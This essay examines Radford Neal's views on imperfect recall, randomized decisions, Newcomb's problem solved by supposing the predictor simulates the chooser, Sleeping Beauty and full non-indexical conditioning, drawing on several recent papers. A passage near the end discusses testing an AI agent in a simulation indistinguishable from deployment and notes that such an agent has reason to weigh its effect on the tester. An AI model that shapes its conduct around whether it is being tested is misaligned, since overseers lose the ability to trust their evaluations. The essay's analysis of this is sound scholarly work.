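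Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, use a related rule that assigns probabilities only to whole trips. They combine it with evidential decision theory, in which a person treats his choice as evidence of what he does in the same situation elsewhere. When all the decision points look alike, as on these roads, only a strategy that is optimal when planned in advance passes the resulting test. The three-intersection driver would compare 6.5 with 7 and exit.

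The driver can count intersections and take his other choices as given, or he can count trips and treat his choices as changing together. Both methods support 2/3 in the original problem. The answer 0.53 comes from mixing the two, counting intersections but treating the choices as changing together. This mixing is a good reason to distrust 0.53, and a better one than a general suspicion of self-locating probabilities.

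Neal's single-vote calculation belongs with the first method, which accepts some worse plans but is easier to use on large problems. Finding the best plan under imperfect recall is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Tewolde and colleagues show that a program can look for strategies that pass the causal test if it repeatedly makes small improvements to a plan. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026), a paper on algorithms for such problems, also uses causal decision theory to handle absent-mindedness.

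### Why the driver has to randomize

If the driver flips a coin at home to choose between always continuing and always exiting, his expected payoff is an average of 1 and 0, so it can't be more than 1. This is the traditional Bayesian case against randomizing, and it is correct for that coin. But if he randomizes afresh at each intersection, he sometimes continues at the first and exits at the second. At p = 2/3, he gets home this way on two trips in nine, which is impossible under any fixed rule.

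The ball-drawers could replace their randomized rules with definite ones, one person at a time, without making the group worse off. The driver has a single rule that he may use twice on the same trip, so he can't replace it at one intersection and keep it at the other.

The economist Itzhak Gilboa instead modeled the driver as two independent agents, each equally likely to reach the first intersection. If both follow the same rule, the equilibrium is again 2/3. But they could also settle on one always exiting and the other always continuing, which would get them home half the time, for an average payoff of 2. Piccione and Rubinstein object that the original driver can't do this. He has no name or number that differs between the two intersections, so he can't take one agent's role at the first and the other's at the second.

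They also doubted that a random device would always be available, and thought the puzzle was strongest without one. The driver's best plan is then to continue every time. But at an intersection, a driver following that plan gives even odds to being at the first or second, so exiting is worth 2 and continuing is worth 1. If he instead plans to exit whenever he sees an intersection, he must be at the first, where exiting gets him nothing. Neither fixed choice passes the single-decision test. Neal's addition to the standard theory is therefore essential here, because without randomizing, the best plan differs from the best action at an intersection.

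In *Why Be Random?* (2019), the philosopher Thomas Icard argues that limited memory gives even an otherwise ideal reasoner a strict reason to randomize. In one of his examples, a driver will meet 35 stop signs and has a 10% chance of being caught by a patrol at any sign he skips. A ticket costs 20. Stopping K times costs 1.1 to the power K, because the wear on the car compounds. If he can remember what he did at earlier signs, he should stop 32 times and skip 3, for an expected cost of about 27.1. If he can't, stopping every time costs 28.1 and skipping every time costs 70, but skipping each sign with probability 0.1 costs about 27.4, which recovers most of the saving that memory would give him.

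Icard's other examples don't involve forgetting one's own actions. Suppose someone has to guess whether a series of tosses comes from a coin that lands heads 99% of the time or one that lands heads 90% of the time. They can remember only their current guess. The best rule without randomness is to guess the 99% coin until a tail appears, then guess the 90% coin from then on. By 500 tosses this is barely better than chance, because even the 99% coin will almost certainly have produced a tail. If the guesser instead switches back to the 99% coin with a probability of about 3% after each head, the guess is right at least 77% of the time after a few dozen tosses.

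Tewolde and colleagues describe a similar need to randomize in a recommendation system that runs on many phones and can't coordinate them during the day. If every phone follows the same fixed rule, every user sees the same content and the system learns very little.

But forgetting alone doesn't make randomizing necessary. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* points out that a team with a common goal is equivalent to one person who has imperfect recall but isn't absent-minded, since each member makes a separate decision. Neal's twenty people are such a team. In the reversed bet, they need a random device only if they must all follow the same rule, as the driver must.

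## Neal's warning about unrealistic thought experiments

The Absent-Minded Driver forgets an intersection completely but remembers his plan perfectly. Nobody's memory works like that, so it is reasonable to ask how much we should adjust a theory of rational choice to fit his case. Neal has warned twice about thought experiments of this kind, though he doesn't object to them just for being strange.

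He gave the fuller version of the warning in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). He argues that people grant a fantastic assumption because it "might be true", then keep reasoning from everyday premises that the assumption rules out. His short example is the Chinese Room, the philosopher John Searle's argument that no computer can understand Chinese. Searle imagines a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following a program's rules by hand. Critics reply that the person and the room together form a system that does understand. Searle's defenders then suppose that the person memorizes the whole program. One of them, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, ridiculed the idea that a second, Chinese-speaking mind would appear in the person's head, since psychiatrists have never recorded such a case.

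Neal answers that the computers of 2006 were already at least a billion times faster than a person following rules by hand and had at least a billion times as much memory. Someone who could do that work in his head would be unlike any patient a psychiatrist has met, so we can't learn from the psychiatric literature what would be going on in his mind. The objection is fair whatever one thinks about computers and understanding, because Harnad's argument needs the man to be superhuman in one step and an ordinary patient in the next.

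In *Reflective consistency, randomized decisions, and the dangers of unrealistic thought experiments*, Neal added that people shouldn't abandon standard methods as soon as a tricky case leads them into a mistake. He also wrote that imagining computer programs that always act alike "says basically nothing about actual people". The green-ball bet is realistic enough, since anyone could stage it with two urns, forty balls and twenty friends. But the belief that all the green-ball holders must choose alike is unrealistic, and fits the version with copies much better.

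### Newcomb's problem with the predictor explained

Neal's main example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. A person sees two boxes. The first holds $1,000 and the second holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both or only the second. A predictor with an excellent record has already put the million in the second box if he expected her to take only that one, and left it empty otherwise.

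People who take one box almost always leave with $1 million, and people who take both almost always leave with $1,000. But the money is already in place, so taking both boxes gets a person $1,000 more whatever the second box holds. Causal decision theory therefore recommends taking both. Nozick agreed, and pointed out that a friend who could see inside the boxes would advise the same choice.

Neal would find this convincing if philosophers hadn't overlooked how the predictor makes the prediction. People predict each other every day, but a hard choice can depend on almost any memory. In *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, Aaronson (2005) gives the example of a person who counts the letters in three details from a childhood memory and takes one box because the total, 27, is odd. Aaronson calls reliable prediction of this choice "you-complete", because anyone who could do it could predict everything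 else about you too. Neal had written a paper on the same idea some twenty years before his 2006 paper, but the journal *Mind* rejected it.

Both conclude that the predictor must run a detailed simulation of the person. If functionalism is true, meaning that a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, the simulation is conscious and can't tell that it is a simulation, so you can't tell whether you are the simulation or the real person. If you are the simulation, choosing only one box causes the predictor to put a million dollars in the real person's second box.

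Let s be the probability that you are the simulation, and suppose you care about the real you's money as your own. Taking one box gains $1,000,000 if you are the simulation and costs $1,000 if you aren't, so it is better when

1,000,000s > 1,000(1 − s), or s > 1/1,001.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) calculate in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that the advantage at even odds is $499,500. They cite Neal's paper among the sources of the idea. Causal decision theory now recommends taking one box, which is also what a person would want to commit to beforehand.

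Neal thinks Nozick's friend would now recommend taking one box too. That is right only if the predictor might also be simulating the friend. A friend who knows that the predictor simulates only participants can be sure that he and the person beside him are both real, so he would still recommend taking both boxes.

### Does the simulation have to care?

A simulation that the predictor switches off a minute later has no use for money, so Neal supposes that it sympathizes with the original, or that "you" always meant to give the winnings to charity. The simulation needs very little sympathy: if you are equally likely to be the simulation or the original, taking one box is better as long as the simulation values a dollar paid to the original at more than a tenth of a cent of its own. The charity version requires no sympathy between copies, and philosophers would disagree about Newcomb's problem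 just as much if the money went to famine relief.

Whether a simulation would be conscious matters more. Someone certain that no computer program has experiences can conclude from her own experiences that she is real, and take both boxes. An accurate simulation will produce the same choice, so she will find the second box empty, but Neal's argument gives her no reason to choose differently. Cooper and colleagues suggest she might identify with the prediction anyway, on the grounds that anything certain to act exactly as she does counts as a copy of her. The argument would then no longer need functionalism about consciousness, but it would depend on a rather surprising rule about who she might be instead of on uncertainty about a fact.

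A commenter on Neal's post, apparently Neal himself, extends the argument to two related problems. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays. In the hitchhiker problem, a driver will rescue a stranded traveller only if he expects the traveller to pay him once they reach town, when paying no longer benefits the traveller. The commenter thinks that people who refuse to betray or cheat haven't really accepted the terms of these problems, which require someone who cares nothing for the other person, has no reputation to lose and doesn't mind breaking a promise. If the driver can somehow tell in advance whether the traveller will pay, the commenter says the only plausible method is to simulate him. The traveller should then pay, because he may be the simulation.

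The first half of this is shrewd, but the second is weaker, because drivers routinely judge strangers by their faces and manner, often wrongly, without simulating them. A traveller who has won a driver over in this way knows when he gets to town that he is real. If he has no conscience and no reputation to protect, then according to causal decision theory he should keep his money.

Neal addresses other methods of prediction in a footnote. Because Nozick had excluded backward causation, Neal says it is up to anyone who takes the problem seriously as a paradox to suggest how accurate prediction could work without backward causation or simulation. This is reasonable for a nearly perfect predictor, but with these payoffs the predictor only has to be right more than 50.05% of the time for one-boxers to do better on average. If a party host guesses from a questionnaire, without simulating anyone,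 and correctly predicts 60% of one-boxers and 60% of two-boxers, the one-boxers average $600,000 and the two-boxers $401,000.

Another of Neal's footnotes suggests a partial reply. If the host's mistakes come from missing some particular argument, a guest who has thought of that argument needn't believe that the 60% applies to her. But many guests will have no such knowledge. Neal would presumably tell them to take both boxes. That answer is coherent but not reflectively consistent, because before filling in the questionnaire each guest would want to become a person who takes only one. Neal's argument therefore restores reflective consistency when the predictor simulates people, but not when he is merely a good judge of character.

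### How far the method goes

Cooper and colleagues work out how generally a person can make causal decision theory agree with the best prior plan by giving some probability to being the predictor's simulation. They start with a predictor who is right 75% of the time because he simulates the person only if a coin lands tails. If it lands heads, he decides at random whether to fill the second box.

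The chance that you are the simulation depends on how you answer the disputed Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a coin. They wake her on Monday and, if the coin landed tails, again on Tuesday after erasing her memory of Monday. "Halfers" say that when she wakes, the probability of heads is still 1/2. "Thirders", including Neal, say it is 1/3, because tails produces twice as many awakenings. In the Newcomb case, halfers put the chance that you are the simulation at 1/4 and thirders put it at 1/3. Both are so far above 1/1,001 that the dispute makes no difference.

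The choice between thirder and halfer probabilities does matter when the predictor is barely better than chance. Suppose he simulates you with probability r and otherwise guesses at random. The best prior plan is to take one box if r is above 1/1,000. A thirder assigns probability r/(1 + r) to being the simulation, and so switches to one box at that same threshold. A halfer assigns r/2 and doesn't switch until r reaches about 1/500. Cooper and colleagues build on the thirder's method, which permits the best plan whenever the other decision-makers are exact copies, as it did for the driver.

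Their own theorems cover predictors and twins who respond to a person's strategy in more complicated ways. If somebody could produce the response by running a fixed number of independent simulations and acting on the results, causal decision theory permits the best plan. They prove the same for any response that changes smoothly (differentiably) with the strategy, even if no fixed number of simulations could reproduce it.

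As on the road with three intersections, causal decision theory can also permit worse plans. In one of their examples, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who counts as cooperating only if she cooperates on two separate awakenings. Theodora behaves as if, on each awakening, she simulated Dorothea three times and followed the majority five times in six. Dorothea therefore gives probability 6/7 to being one of the six simulations. Her best plan is to cooperate with probability 0.88, which is worth about 2.19 on a scale where mutual cooperation is worth 3 and mutual betrayal 2. Causal decision theory permits that plan, but it also permits never cooperating, which is worth 2.08. It even permits the worst plan available, cooperating with probability 0.36, which is worth 1.68.

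The method can also fail outright if the response jumps, as with a predictor who fills the box only for people above some exact threshold. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one such problem, causal decision theory rejects the best plan whatever reasonable beliefs a person has about who she is. Beliefs count as reasonable here if she gives some probability to being any exact copy that might exist, thinks that her action makes the copy's action more likely, and gives no probability to situations that can't occur.

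The more general theorem requires some odd beliefs. In a second version of the twins' problem, no fixed number of simulations matches Theodora's behaviour, and Dorothea gives probability 5/6 to being Theodora. Infinitely many other probabilities would work as well. Cooper and colleagues openly look for beliefs that justify good policies, but Neal's 2006 paper defines probabilities as justified degrees of belief, and it is hard to see what evidence could justify these. If the twins wore differently coloured shoes, Dorothea could tell which twin she was by looking at her feet. Neal's original argument covers fewer cases, but the reason it gives a person to think she might be a simulation doesn't depend on which decision she hopes to defend.

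### Copies, programs and Neal's own rule

Ape in the coat objected that it was misguided to call a scenario unrealistic and assume it would never matter when people could easily code it today. This is plainly right for Newcomb's problem. One program can choose between the boxes, while a second runs the first to predict its choice, fills the boxes accordingly, and runs it again. Neal's analysis applies here without a brain scanner. The second program may not even need to simulate the first, since it could sometimes work out the choice from the code, just as anyone can see that 6,418 × 7,233 is even without multiplying.

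Neal wrote in 2023 that nobody would have a reason to run a person-like program more than once on exactly the same inputs, except to guard against hardware errors. Tewolde and colleagues had described such a reason earlier that year. Someone may simulate an AI agent to check that it will be trustworthy when another instance of it acts in the real world. The check is most informative if the agent can't tell the two situations apart, so the tester wants the inputs to match. Neal was therefore wrong about what people do with software, but this doesn't undermine his treatment of Newcomb's problem. His simulated participant has a reason to consider its effect on the predictor. An agent that cares about what happens after a test, and can't tell whether it is in one, has the same reason to consider its effect on the tester.

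Exact copies are also a problem for Neal's own rule about evidence, full non-indexical conditioning. Under this rule, a person takes into account everything she knows, including all her memories, but only as evidence that someone with those memories exists. She leaves out the fact that she is that person.

*Anthropics*, a LessWrong post, describes a case where the rule is inconsistent over time. Suppose the universe contains either one of you or 100 identical copies, with equal probability. At first all the copies have the same memories, so somebody with your memories exists either way, and the probability of 100 copies stays at 1/2. Then each copy watches its own 20 coin tosses. Some copy is about 100 times as likely to see your particular sequence if there are 100 copies, so the probability rises to 99%. Any sequence would have the same effect, so you could have predicted the rise before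 the first toss. If you then forgot all but one toss, the probability would fall to 2/3.

One reader replied that the two probabilities answer slightly different questions. Neal had already rejected a similar defence from Ape in the coat, so he could hardly use this one. He says instead that the rule is meant for a universe too small to contain exact duplicates of people. By his rough estimate, a chance duplicate of your memories would require a universe larger than the part we can observe by a factor of 10 to the power of about 30 billion. On LessWrong he admitted that he didn't know how to fix the rule for universes that large, but he didn't expect the fix to change its answers to local problems. He compared this to physicists in 1850, who had unsolved puzzles about light but still trusted Newton's physics to predict whether a bridge would collapse.

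That is a sensible attitude toward cosmology, but it is harder to maintain in Newcomb's problem, where Neal relies on a near-perfect duplicate. His rule gives probabilities for what the universe contains, so if the simulation has exactly your memories, it doesn't determine how likely you are to be the simulation. He needs another principle for that, such as splitting the probability evenly, though almost any split is enough when the threshold is 1 in 1,001.

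### Ordinary versions of strange cases

The LessWrong post *hardened problems make brittle models* proposes testing a new decision problem by first playing it as a parlor game between normal people for about ten dollars. If the attempt fails, the inventor has learned something about the problem. Several readers still defended extreme cases. One said that setting a predictor's accuracy to 100% just removes a variable, and another compared such cases to unit tests, which check one part of a program on its own. A third, who had left academic philosophy, used to dismiss such cases as irrelevant but later found them "glaringly applicable" to decisions about aid and the long-term future.

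These are good defences of an idealization that can be relaxed a little without upsetting the argument, such as the driver's total forgetfulness. If he recognized the second intersection one time in ten, the best probability of continuing at an intersection he didn't recognize would rise from 0.67 to 0.74, and he would still need to randomize. The near-perfect predictor is different, because if the host were right only 60% of the time, Neal's reason for taking one box would disappear.

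Neal treats Sleeping Beauty as one of the less harmful unrealistic thought experiments. He calls perfect memory erasure "only mildly fantastic", but objects when philosophers add that Beauty's experiences on Monday and Tuesday are identical. In any realistic version they would differ in some detail, such as whether a fly crawls up the wall or down it. Two awakenings then give two chances for her exact experiences to occur, so his rule assigns heads a probability of 1/3.

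He also offers a version with no memory loss. A sailor has a woman in each of two ports, and both want a child by him. He tosses a coin and has one child on heads and two on tails. On heads, he picks the mother whose city comes first in *The Sailor's Guide to Ports*, which he hasn't read. You are his child, you know all this, and you have never seen the book. Your birth was certain on tails but had only an even chance on heads, so the probability that you are an only child is 1/3. Your mother, who always knew which child was hers, would reason the same way. If you later learn that your city comes first, you know you would have been born either way, so the probability returns to 1/2, as Beauty's does when she learns that it is Monday.
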